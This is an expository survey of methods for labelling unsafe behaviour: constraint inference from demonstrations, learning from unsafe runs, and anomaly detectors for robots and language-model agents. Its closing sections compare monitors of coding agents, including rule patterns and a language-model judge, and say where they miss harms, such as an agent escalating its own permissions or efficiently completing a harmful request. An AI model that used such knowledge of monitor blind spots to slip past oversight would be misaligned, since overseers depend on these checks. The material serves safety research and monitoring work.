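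### Avoided, unrewarding or merely unvisited

The owner avoids the laptop's cell because of the laptop, and ignores row 4 because it is long. The owner might skip row 3 purely out of habit. In each case, the record contains a cell that nobody entered, and the program can use only the assumed reward to distinguish these reasons.

Suppose the owner likes the view from row 1 and takes it all ten times. After forbidding the laptop's cell, the program would forbid a cell at one end of row 3, because this cuts off rows 3 and 4 and narrows the gap by 0.76. The robot would then wrongly learn to stay out of half the room. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this mistake by dropping the assumption that all experts want the same thing. It groups similar trajectories, learns each group's preferences, and infers the constraints that all the groups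 share. That would help if somebody else in the house regularly used row 3.

With no limit on the constraint's size, the best-scoring constraint forbids everything the expert did not do, because forbidding something that no demonstration contains never makes the demonstrations less probable. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time and stopping early.

The inferred constraint can also be too narrow. Their method rejects any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so if the owner carelessly carries one mug over the laptop, the program can no longer forbid that cell. In their nine-by-nine grid, the program missed a forbidden diagonal move up and to the left because the goal was at the bottom right, so nobody would have moved that way. When 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor, the program correctly inferred that something was in the middle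 of the room, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and also marked three cells outside it.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) describe a task in which a simulated four-legged robot had to stay above −3 on a line. From a single demonstration, their method put the boundary at −2.05, which forbids almost a unit of safe ground. An earlier method, ICSDICE, put it at −3.99, which permits about a unit of unsafe ground. Zhang and colleagues link their own error to a demonstration that was further from optimal than those in their other tasks.

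If the demonstrations don't settle whether a state is safe, its label should record the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as surely safe or surely unsafe only if it has that status under every constraint consistent with the demonstrations. If the owner always takes the shortest permitted route, the cells of rows 1 and 3 would be safe, the laptop's cell unsafe, and the power strip's cell unknown, which is a much better training label for it than "safe".

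### Learning the constraint with a neural network

A program can list the twelve cells of the room, but not every position of a robot arm. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replaces the list with a neural network that estimates whether an action in a given state is permitted. In training, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, then the network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the two steps repeat. Behaviour typical of the agent but not of the expert becomes part of the constraint. For instance, an agent that carried mugs straight over the laptop would provide an example of unsafe behaviour, which the expert's demonstrations lack.

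This comparison can go wrong where the agent and the expert do the same thing. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) points out that earlier training methods treat every state the agent visits as unsafe, so they can mislabel states that the expert also visited. An expert may also accept a small risk of an accident when outcomes are uncertain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the likelihood method to such cases and estimate the expert's tolerance of risk along with the constraint.

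Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the constraint inferred from safe demonstrations covers all the states from which failure is inevitable. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore learn a broader constraint than its designers might expect. The paper gives the example of a driver avoiding trees in a forest. A car that is too close to a tree and moving too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but it will. A safe driver never enters that state and never hits a tree, so safe demonstrations cannot separate the two.

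With this approach, the unsafe label starts when the crash became unavoidable rather than at the crash itself. That suits a monitor that has to act early, but the moment depends on the vehicle. A small car can still stop from some states where a lorry can't, so a constraint inferred from the lorry would forbid those states and one inferred from the car would permit them.

Most of these methods let an agent explore, and the agent may cause accidents while it learns. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using only safe demonstrations. Their program learns how the system moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts what would follow over a short stretch, so no robot has to carry out the changed actions. If the program predicts that a change would earn more reward than the expert's own actions, including the reward expected later, it treats the change as probably unsafe.

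In four simulated mazes, the unsafe areas inferred this way overlapped the true ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE scored 0.425, even though it also had data that could include violations. A planner that used the inferred maps spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its steps in forbidden areas because it sometimes clipped corners. The method still needs a known reward, as well as good predictions about behaviour that the demonstrations do not contain.

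#### A Q-learning method without an explicit constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train a safer policy without inferring the constraint. Their method, SafeQIL, adjusts Q-values, which estimate the total reward an agent will receive if it takes an action and continues from there. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, a penalty largely replaces the task reward, and training lowers the Q-value if it exceeds an estimate taken from a matching demonstration. This reduces the influence of large rewards in unfamiliar states, and an agent that strays can still learn to return to familiar ones.

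They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which infers a range of plausible constraints. Cost in this table measures safety violations, so lower is better:

| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, VICRL | Cost, no constraint | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching goals | 34.2 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 11.4 |
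| Circling | 29.3 | 5.5 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 70.1 | 34.7 | 299.3 | −3.8 | −14.1 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 57.2 | 55.8 | 245.4 | −0.6 | −9.1 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30% to 92% compared with an agent trained without constraints. But its reward was negative on the last two tasks, and on the circling task VICRL was safer for about the same reward. The button result also varied widely across the three training attempts, with a standard deviation of 73. Forty demonstrations per task were not enough to produce a safe policy, even though the human demonstrators had a cost of zero on all four tasks. SafeQIL also does not label what is forbidden. Its classifier measures familiarity, much like the anomaly detectors engineers fit to successful demonstrations.

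### Adding a written rule to the demonstrations

An older experiment shows how badly a policy can turn out even when every demonstration is safe. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) studied a method that infers a reward, rather than a constraint, from demonstrations. An agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid with some unsafe cells, and on each step it had a 20% chance of moving at random. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but Zhou and Li used 10,000 demonstrations in which it never did.

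The policy learned from these demonstrations had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The inferred reward was high at the goal and about equally low everywhere else, so the agent treated unsafe cells like any other cell away from the goal. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have helped, because 10,000 had not distinguished the unsafe cells from their neighbours.

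Zhou and Li then added an explicit specification in temporal logic that limited the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps. A program checks each new policy against the limit. If the policy fails, the program produces a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability is over the limit. The next round of learning looks for a policy close to the expert's demonstrations and far from the counterexamples. With a limit of 20%, the resulting policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5% the chance was 4.2%.

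Stricter limits on the chance of breaking a safety rule can make a policy less useful. In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the policy learned from demonstrations alone kept the pole up for 165 steps on average but had a 49.1% chance of breaking the rule. With a limit of 10%, the chance fell to 7.2% and the average to 136 steps. With a limit of 5%, the chance fell to 0.04% and the average to 83 steps. In another task, where a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, the car never reached the top with a limit of 20%.

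Like any written rule, the specification worked only because someone had already identified the unsafe cells. The calculated probabilities are also only as accurate as the program's model of the grid.

### Demonstrations of what not to do

Ten careful demonstrations did not show that the program should forbid the power strip's cell, but a recording of one spill there might. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran call such recordings "non-preferred trajectories" in two papers from 2026. Each recording has a single label for the whole run, which doesn't show which steps were unsafe. The thirty-step run with the running tap had the same problem, since most of its actions were harmless.

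Comparing many runs can narrow down the fault. The robot opens the tap in both safe and unsafe runs, but it walks away from running water only in the unsafe ones. A program that must give unsafe runs a higher total penalty can therefore do so by penalizing walking away from the running water.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, in *SafeMIL*, make this comparison with a small set of unsafe runs and a larger set of unlabelled runs, some safe and some not. Comparing one run from each set could mislead the program, because the unlabelled run may also be unsafe. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of runs, called bags. If 30% of the unlabelled runs are safe, one run drawn at random is safe 30% of the time, but a bag of 16 contains at least one safe run 99.7% of the time. A neural network gives every action in every state a cost between 0 and 1. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the score of a bag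 of *K* runs is:

score = (1/K) × Σ<sub>runs</sub> Σ<sub>steps</sub> cost(state, action)

Training raises the scores of bags of unsafe runs above those of mixed bags. The policy then learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows the larger collection to contain many degrees of unsafe behaviour. It compares short stretches of runs and trains the network to represent steps from the same stretch similarly. It also estimates the long-term cost of each action, so the policy can learn to avoid actions that look safe but later lead to harm.

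The two papers use the same six simulated tasks. In three, a robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it must navigate round hazards. The baselines include plain imitation, methods that learn to prefer the mixed runs to the unsafe ones, and SafeDICE, an earlier method for learning from non-preferred runs. SafeMIL was given 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled runs, and its median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best baseline's. However, T-REX, one of the preference methods, was safer on a navigation task. OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than its best baseline. Its results worsened gradually as the number of unsafe runs fell from 50 to 5, but it still did better than the baselines.

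These figures measure accumulated cost relative to a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, not the violation rate, so a policy with a low average cost could still break a limit in many runs. The data were also favourable, because even the unsafe runs earned high rewards. If a household robot's unsafe runs were also its clumsiest, the network might assign the cost to clumsiness rather than danger. If every recorded spill involved the same blue mug, the network might learn to avoid blue mugs.

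### The cost and risk of each kind of demonstration

A safe demonstration mainly requires the expert's time. Papadopoulos and Vouros's demonstrators controlled their simulated robots from a keyboard, and Scobee and Sastry's volunteers only had to walk across a floor. But each task reveals only the hazards on routes the demonstrator would otherwise be tempted to take, so the engineer needs a variety of tasks as well as many demonstrations. Somebody also has to check that the demonstrations are safe.

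Deliberately demonstrating unsafe behaviour can be much more expensive. Zhou and Li note that a failure may do irreparable damage, such as wrecking a vehicle, and that methods which need many failed demonstrations can be very expensive. Burnwal and colleagues point out in *SafeMIL* that unsafe runs often turn up without being staged, for example in records of vehicle accidents or in chatbot users' reports of toxic replies. Marking such a run as unsafe is also easier than assigning a cost to every step. The damage has already happened, so using the record adds no new risk. But these records contain only hazards that have already caused trouble and been reported, so a hazard such as a towel on a heater may be missing until it has caused a fire.

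Unsafe runs can also come from a simulator. Alternatively, the owner can stage the mistake in a real room with a harmless substitute, for example by carrying an empty mug over the power strip and marking the run as unsafe. The record must then list the mug as full, or the program may learn that empty mugs are dangerous.

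## Flagging unusual behaviour with anomaly detection

An anomaly detector can flag a hazard that nobody has described in a rule or shown in a demonstration, such as the damp towel on the heater. To build one, an engineer collects normal runs, perhaps 200 afternoons of fetching water and tidying the kitchen, and sets some of them aside. A program uses the rest to learn an anomaly score, which measures how much an observation or action differs from the normal data. The engineer then scores the runs set aside and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed. The program flags any new run whose score passes the threshold and records the step where this happened. A person then judges whether each flagged run is unsafe or only unusual, and those verdicts become the unsafe-behaviour labels.

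The threshold has to come from separate runs because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. A threshold based on the training data would probably be too low, and the detector might then flag the robot's normal behaviour.

### Three kinds of anomaly score

The simplest anomaly score is the distance between a new observation and the known ones. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel works badly, because a cloud passing over the sun changes every pixel. A neural network therefore reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, called features, before the comparison. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a version that sorts the features of the normal data into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster's centre. Another version, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much each feature normally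 varies. If the features vary independently, its formula is:

distance² = Σ ((feature − mean) / standard deviation)²

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for a mug's position on the counter and 2 degrees for its tilt while the robot carries it. A mug 10 centimetres from its average position adds 1 to the sum, and a mug tilted 10 degrees more than average adds 25.

A density score is based on how probable an observation is, given the normal data. This helps when distance from the average would be misleading. For example, a robot that always stands at either the sink or the desk has an average position in the middle of the room, where it never stops, and a good density estimate would give that spot a low probability. Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution.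 A familiar observation is usually converted to a point near the centre of that distribution and an unfamiliar one to a point further out, so the score is the squared distance from the centre.

Random network distillation measures how badly one network copies another. The engineer sets up a network, *g*, with random weights and never trains it. Its outputs mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same output. A second network, *f*, learns to reproduce those outputs on the normal data. The score of an observation *x* is:

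score(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

Suppose each network produces two numbers. For a familiar view of the sink, *g* gives (0.2, −0.5) and *f* gives (0.3, −0.4), so the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. For the towel on the heater, *g* gives (0.2, 0.4), but *f* was not trained on anything similar and gives (0.9, −0.6), so the score is 0.7² + 1.0² = 1.49. The method depends on *f* copying *g* poorly where it lacks training data. If the towel on the heater produces nearly the same features as a towel on its rail, *f* will copy *g* well and the score will stay low.

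### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction turns the scores of the runs set aside, called calibration runs, into a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. The program takes the highest score in each of *N* normal runs and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. Suppose a new normal run comes from the same source, so that every ordering of the *N* + 1 runs is equally likely. The new run's peak then has the same chance of taking any of the *N* + 1 places. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of the original peaks, the new peak exceeds it only by taking one of the top *N* + 1 − *k* places, so:

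P(false alarm) ≤ (N + 1 − k) / (N + 1)

To keep this at or below a tolerated rate *a*, *k* must be at least (*N* + 1)(1 − *a*). The lowest threshold that qualifies has the rank:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 successful runs per task and tolerated a false-alarm rate of 5%. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. A new successful run exceeds this threshold only if its peak is the highest of all 20, which has a probability of one in 20.

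Using the peak of each run applies the limit to the whole run. A 5% limit on each step would be far too loose because false alarms add up over a run, as they do when a language model judges every step.

Ten calibration runs are too few for a 5% false-alarm limit, because a new run has a one-in-eleven chance (9%) of having the highest peak score. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) nevertheless set the threshold for a chair-pushing robot at the 95th percentile of ten runs. One of the ten successful test runs then raised a false alarm, which is consistent with a 9% chance, although ten test runs are too few to establish a rate.

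The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A set of 19 runs has a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving the detector a false-alarm rate above 10%. Huang and colleagues saw two false alarms in 80 successful test runs, or 2.5%, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 9%. When they trained the detector from four random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%.

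The 5% limit holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true if the owner moves house or installs a new policy on the robot. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch unsafe runs. A detector that scored every run at random would meet it but flag only 5% of the unsafe runs. Agia points out that a guarantee about catching failures would require failed runs for calibration, which these methods are designed to do without.

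### Training on successes alone

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for robots that learn by imitating people. These robots are normally trained only on successful demonstrations, so a failed run should look unfamiliar. The researchers fitted several anomaly scores to the demonstrations and calibrated the threshold on the robot's own successful runs. The threshold varies during a run because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be abnormal while the arm crosses an empty table. At each moment, it is the average score for that moment plus a conformal margin.

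FAIL-Detect was tested on 2,000 simulated runs but only 50 real ones, because testing real robots takes up a lot of people's time. The simulated tasks included putting a square part on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. In some tests the camera jumped by 10 centimetres partway through, as if somebody had bumped it. The real robot had two arms and either folded a towel or cleaned up a spill.

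When Xu and colleagues took the most accurate score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector flags and the share of successes that it passes, so a detector that flagged everything would get 50%. An engineer with no failed runs would not know which score to pick, and would probably do somewhat worse. The most consistent choice was logpZO, followed by random network distillation.

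These figures measure task failure rather than harm, but the timing of the alarms is encouraging for labelling onset steps. In the examples Xu and colleagues examined, the score jumped as the square slipped out of the gripper or as the hammer fell between the two arms.

Thresholds calibrated in the original setting worked less well when the real-world setting changed. In one test, the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand and put a blue spatula beside it. In another, they gave the cleaning robot a green towel, although it had trained only with white and grey ones. Most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. In simulation, by contrast, the original thresholds still worked well after the camera had moved.

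Xu and colleagues suggest that the false alarms occurred because the real robot was slow or jerky in the new settings even when it succeeded, and that such runs should perhaps count as failures. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the quality of the movement matters, but it changes the definition of failure to suit the detector. Their other remedy, calibrating on successful runs from the new setting, worked better. It requires several such runs, so it can't help when the robot first starts working there.

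### Adding actions, movement and objects

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* introduces FIPER, which reduces false alarms by requiring two kinds of evidence. It applies random network distillation to the features that the policy uses, and it measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do by generating many possible action sequences from the same observation. If a robot can pass a table on either side, the sequences form two tight groups, which is normal. If the sequences are widely scattered, the policy is probably uncertain. FIPER measures the scatter by entropy, which stays low for two tight groups, whereas the variance would be high in both cases.

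Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO. The results depended heavily on whether an alarm needed both scores or only one, and on the type of threshold:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both scores | One conformal threshold for the run | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores | Separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% |
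| Either score | One conformal threshold for the run | 93% | 57% |
| Either score | Separate threshold at each step | 100% | 95% |

The 78% comes from the second row, where FIPER wrongly flagged about a third of the successful runs. The thresholds in that row were set separately at each step, so they lack the conformal guarantee. Even the first row's threshold, which has the guarantee, produced 13% false alarms, more than the 1% to 10% the researchers allowed, presumably because many of the test runs took place in altered settings. The researchers also used the test results to choose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps to combine, both for FIPER and for the methods they compared it with, so all these figures are somewhat too favourable.

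Some failures are visible only in movement. If a mug slides slowly out of a robot's gripper, each image still shows a mug in a gripper. FoMo-FD, a detector for surgical robots by Huang and colleagues, learns from successful demonstrations how the view should change over a few steps, given the recent images and the commands sent to the robot. It then scores how improbable the actual view is. It detected all 40 runs in which a needle or ring slipped in the gripper, while logpZO, which scores each observation separately, detected 6.

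Huang and colleagues used four tasks, two simulated and two on a real surgical robot with artificial tissue. They tested 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, counting a failure as detected only if the alarm came at or after its onset:

| Score | Failures flagged, camera on wrist | Successes flagged, camera on wrist | Failures flagged, fixed camera | Successes flagged, fixed camera |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
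| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% | 47.2% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

FoMo-FD was far better than its rivals when the camera was on the robot's wrist, but with a fixed camera it missed more than half of the failures and had no clear advantage over logpZO. The position of the camera therefore mattered as much as the choice of score. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or covering the view with simulated blood. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that the policy made on its own. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how it would perform in use.

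A robot may also move normally but do the wrong thing, such as putting the right cup in the wrong place. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks each object and compares its path with that object's paths in successful demonstrations. The anomaly score also rises when objects that normally move together stop doing so. After calibration, the paper's best method had a Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect labels, about 0 for guesses) of 0.675 on one set of tasks and 0.641 on another, compared with 0.220 and 0.329 for the best rival methods.

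Robot-WATCHDOG would miss much of what worries the household robot's owner. Rolland and colleagues left out tasks with liquids and soft materials, which would exclude both the spilled water and the towel. They also recorded only the position of each object's centre, and a mug can tip a long way without its centre moving much.

Their actual alarm rates were lower than the nominal ones. A setting of 5% flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps, and a setting of 99% flagged only 10% to 15%. Part of this gap is expected, because the setting refers to whole runs and the measurements to single steps. But the coefficients above are averages over settings from 80% to 95%, at which most normal runs would nominally trigger a false alarm. Anyone using such a detector should measure its false-alarm rate directly.

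### Harmless novelty and familiar harm

A detector that measures unfamiliarity can be wrong about safety in two ways, and Agia's experiments contain examples of both. One is to flag a run for something unfamiliar that did no harm. In one experiment, a pair of simulated robots had to close a box. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, the robots still succeeded 41% of the time, but three detectors that compared image features with those from normal runs flagged every one of those successes. The same detectors had passed at least 95% of the successes with familiar boxes.

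Agia's alternative, called STAC, checks whether the robot's plans stay consistent and ignores how the scene looks. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out a few of them and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC measures how much the plans differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the run. With the unfamiliar boxes, it passed 93% of the successful runs and flagged 99% of the failures.

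STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where most of the failing policies stalled, drifted away or steadily carried out the wrong plan. Agia then added a model that uses video and a description of the task. Together, the two methods caught 93% of failures, while false alarms rose by seven percentage points. The improvement came from information about what the robot was supposed to achieve, which a record of its usual behaviour might not include.

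A detector also misses harmful behaviour that is already in its reference data, such as leaving tea within a toddler's reach every afternoon. Robot researchers usually choose reference runs because the task succeeded, but a successful run can still be unsafe. If 10% of successful runs are unsafe, roughly as in *SafeCasa*, a random sample of 19 would include at least one unsafe run 86% of the time. If an unsafe run had the highest anomaly score in the sample, it would set the threshold, and the detector would not flag any later run that scored the same or lower.

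The engineer can reduce this problem by checking the reference runs with rules and human reviewers before fitting the detector. Removing the tea runs may still not be enough, because a mug at the edge of a low table looks much like one a few inches further in. A detector fitted only to the safe placement might give both a low anomaly score.

Training a robot directly on the flags would therefore penalise it for successfully closing a new kind of box and do nothing about the tea.

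### What normal data can reveal

Better scores will not eliminate these errors, because normal data alone may not determine what counts as abnormal. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) prove that learning to separate normal from abnormal data is impossible under certain conditions. They note that those conditions may not hold in practice, and identify others under which learning is possible.

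*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows how much the learnability of anomaly detection depends on the assumptions. Assuming that no observation could be both normal and abnormal isn't enough, because any finite collection of normal observations is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two kinds. An unfamiliar point between two known ones might lie on either side of the boundary.

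The problem becomes solvable if normal and abnormal observations are always more than some known distance apart. The program can then treat everything within that distance of a known normal observation as normal and flag the rest. It never misses an abnormal observation, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more normal data. If the normal observations also fit within a region of limited size, the engineer can work out in advance how many the program needs. Without that limit, the program can still succeed, but no fixed number of observations is enough in every case.

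Learning is also possible without a known gap if there is a limit on how abruptly the density of normal or abnormal data can change. But Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If the possible boundaries are varied enough, and nothing restricts how often each kind of observation occurs, no fixed amount of normal data is enough for all of them. They suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and standard tests happen to have helpful properties, such as a clear gap. A towel on a heater may be far from anything in the reference data, but a towel on a rail just above the heater may not be. The difference between a safe and a dangerous height could be a few centimetres.

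In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise distance scores for depending on features that a network learned for some other purpose. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. A dog scored higher than a normal image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, because the network's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. Similarly, if a robot's policy learned only to hang up towels, its features may not show whether the heater below is on.

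Larger networks improve anomaly detection, but slowly. On a difficult set of images, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both the normal and the abnormal images, which a real detector could not do. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was over 5%. No anomaly score based on those features could be expected to do better.

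A more accurate density estimate doesn't always make a better detector either. In another example from Li and colleagues, normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct centre gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although abnormal readings are rarely negative. It scores an abnormal reading above a normal one 86% of the time. A model that wrongly puts the centre of the normal data far below zero gives higher readings higher scores, and it ranks the abnormal reading above the normal one 92% of the time. This error helps only because the abnormal readings tend to be higher than the normal ones. If they were centred on −2 instead, the second model would be right only 8% of the time. An engineer can't tell from normal data which of these cases applies.

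One remedy is to give the detector some examples of abnormal data. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to distinguish keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third category. The examples helped mainly with objects that looked like them. The network recognised bottles and cans as abnormal because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice.

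### Detecting anomalies in language-model agents

Two recent detectors for language-model agents also rely on examples of abnormal behaviour generated by another language model. Advani (2026) first tried ordinary anomaly detectors in *Trajectory Guard*. A language model converted each step of an agent's plan into features, and the detectors looked for plans whose average features were unusual. This worked poorly because one strange step in a ten-step plan shifts the average by only about a tenth of its difference from the other steps. The best detector scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

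Advani then trained a network on 5,752 good trajectories to compress a sequence of steps and reconstruct it, so an incoherent plan should produce a large reconstruction error. The network also learns to match each task with its own trajectory rather than those from other tasks. GPT-5 created anomalies for testing by inserting one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one case, a customer wanted help with roaming charges and a new phone, and GPT-5 added a search for applications to download. In another, the agent closed the music app partway through a music task. The network's F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94 on these tests, and each check took about 32 milliseconds.

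Labelled anomalies indirectly shaped Trajectory Guard, although it looks like an anomaly detector trained only on good behaviour. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set containing GPT-5's insertions, and used the same set to select the model. The matching exercise also supplied a kind of negative example, a plan for the wrong task. This makes Trajectory Guard partly a supervised classifier, tuned to the kinds of mistake that GPT-5 inserts. Since GPT-5 always added steps, the corrupted trajectories were also longer than the originals, which may have made them easier to spot.

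Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and also tested the detector on failures from two outside collections. It caught 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security test and 92% of 184 failures in systems with several agents. These results are better evidence that it can detect anomalies from other sources. But neither collection included normal runs, so the false-alarm rate in these settings is unknown.

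Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, train explicitly on labelled anomalies. They started with 37,625 trajectories from a collection of expert demonstrations, and a language model rejected 3,189 (about 8.5%) as unsound. An anomaly detector fitted to the unfiltered collection would have treated those as normal. To create anomalies, Liu and colleagues altered one step in a good trajectory and had a language model continue from there in keeping with the error, so the altered step automatically marked where the anomaly began. The final dataset had 63,484 trajectories, half normal and half anomalous. When people checked 500, they agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% and with its position in 94.5%.

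Liu and colleagues used these labels to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small language model, which raised its F1 score from 70.43% to 81.81%. The fine-tuned model identified both the right step and what was wrong with it in 53.75% of cases, while none of the models they tested without this fine-tuning reached 10%. Both were required because, in early trials, models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the error. The inserted errors must have been in fairly predictable positions, which may not be true of real errors.

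Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had learned more than patterns specific to particular tasks. They trained a version without any examples of agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, then tested it on those. It detected anomalies almost as well as a model that had trained on such examples, with an F1 of 83.09% against 83.84%, but it located them in only 38.25% of cases, against 52.54%. The new tasks still contained the same three kinds of anomaly, which were failing at the task, wasting steps (such as cleaning the same plate twice) and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. An agent that efficiently carries out a harmful request and then stops may have none of these faults.

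## Choosing and combining the sources

A single written rule could forbid a harmful request that slips past an anomaly detector. Each source misses hazards that another would catch, and the sources also differ in cost:

| Source | Hazards it can label | Set-up cost | Cost per run | False alarms | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Those that somebody wrote down and the record shows | Writing and testing each rule | Almost nothing | Few in the setting the author had in mind, sometimes constant elsewhere | The rule's name and the facts that triggered it |
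| Human judgement | Any that a person can see and recognise | Clear instructions and some training | Seconds or minutes of a person's time | Vary with care and with each reviewer's standard | Yes, if someone asks, but less reliable than the verdict |
| Demonstrations | Those the demonstrator had to go out of the way to avoid | Expert recordings of many different tasks | Almost nothing | Safe places that nobody happened to visit | None, only a place or action to avoid |
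| Anomaly detection | Anything unlike the normal runs | A collection of checked normal runs | Almost nothing | Limited by the threshold until conditions change | None, only a score and a step |

A rule is usually the best choice for a hazard that an engineer can describe and that appears in the record, such as a running tap, because a rule is easy to apply and anyone can check why it labelled something unsafe. Demonstrations suit hazards that are easier to avoid than to describe, such as swinging an arm uncomfortably close to somebody. Anomaly detection is most useful for hazards nobody has thought of.

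Using a language model to review runs is a middle option between using a person and using a program. It costs 0.03 cents per step at the prices Felicia and colleagues give, but the model may share the blind spots of the system it reviews.

### Rules and a language-model judge on the same runs

No published study appears to have tested rules, human reviewers and anomaly detectors on the same runs. StepShield comes closest, with Felicia and colleagues testing two sets of rules, a language-model judge and a combination on 216 coding-agent runs, half of them unsafe. They had not used these runs to develop the rules.

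| Detector | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Detected runs flagged in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 constraint categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Patterns first, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The constraints flagged safe runs slightly more often than unsafe ones, so their alarms were no evidence that a run was unsafe.

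The last column shows what Felicia and colleagues call the early intervention rate. It is the share of flagged unsafe runs in which the first alarm comes at the onset step or within the next three steps. If an agent first does something wrong at step 10, a first alarm at any step from 10 to 13 counts. An alarm at step 14 is too late, and one at step 9 gets no credit because the agent had done nothing wrong yet. The rate leaves out unsafe runs that the detector misses. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all unsafe runs flagged in time, which is about 85% for the judge and about 20% for the patterns.

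The patterns fired too early because they match pieces of code that also occur in ordinary work. A pattern for `chmod`, a command that changes who may use a file, would match both when an agent installs a program and when it gives itself extra permissions. Runs in the full dataset average about 13 steps. If each ordinary step had only an 11% chance of matching a pattern, 78% of safe runs of that length would contain at least one match. A run that went wrong at step 8 would have a 56% chance of an alarm before that step. In fact, more than three-quarters of the patterns' alarms came before the violation. Flagging every run at a random step would have scored 24% for timing, so the patterns did no better than chance.

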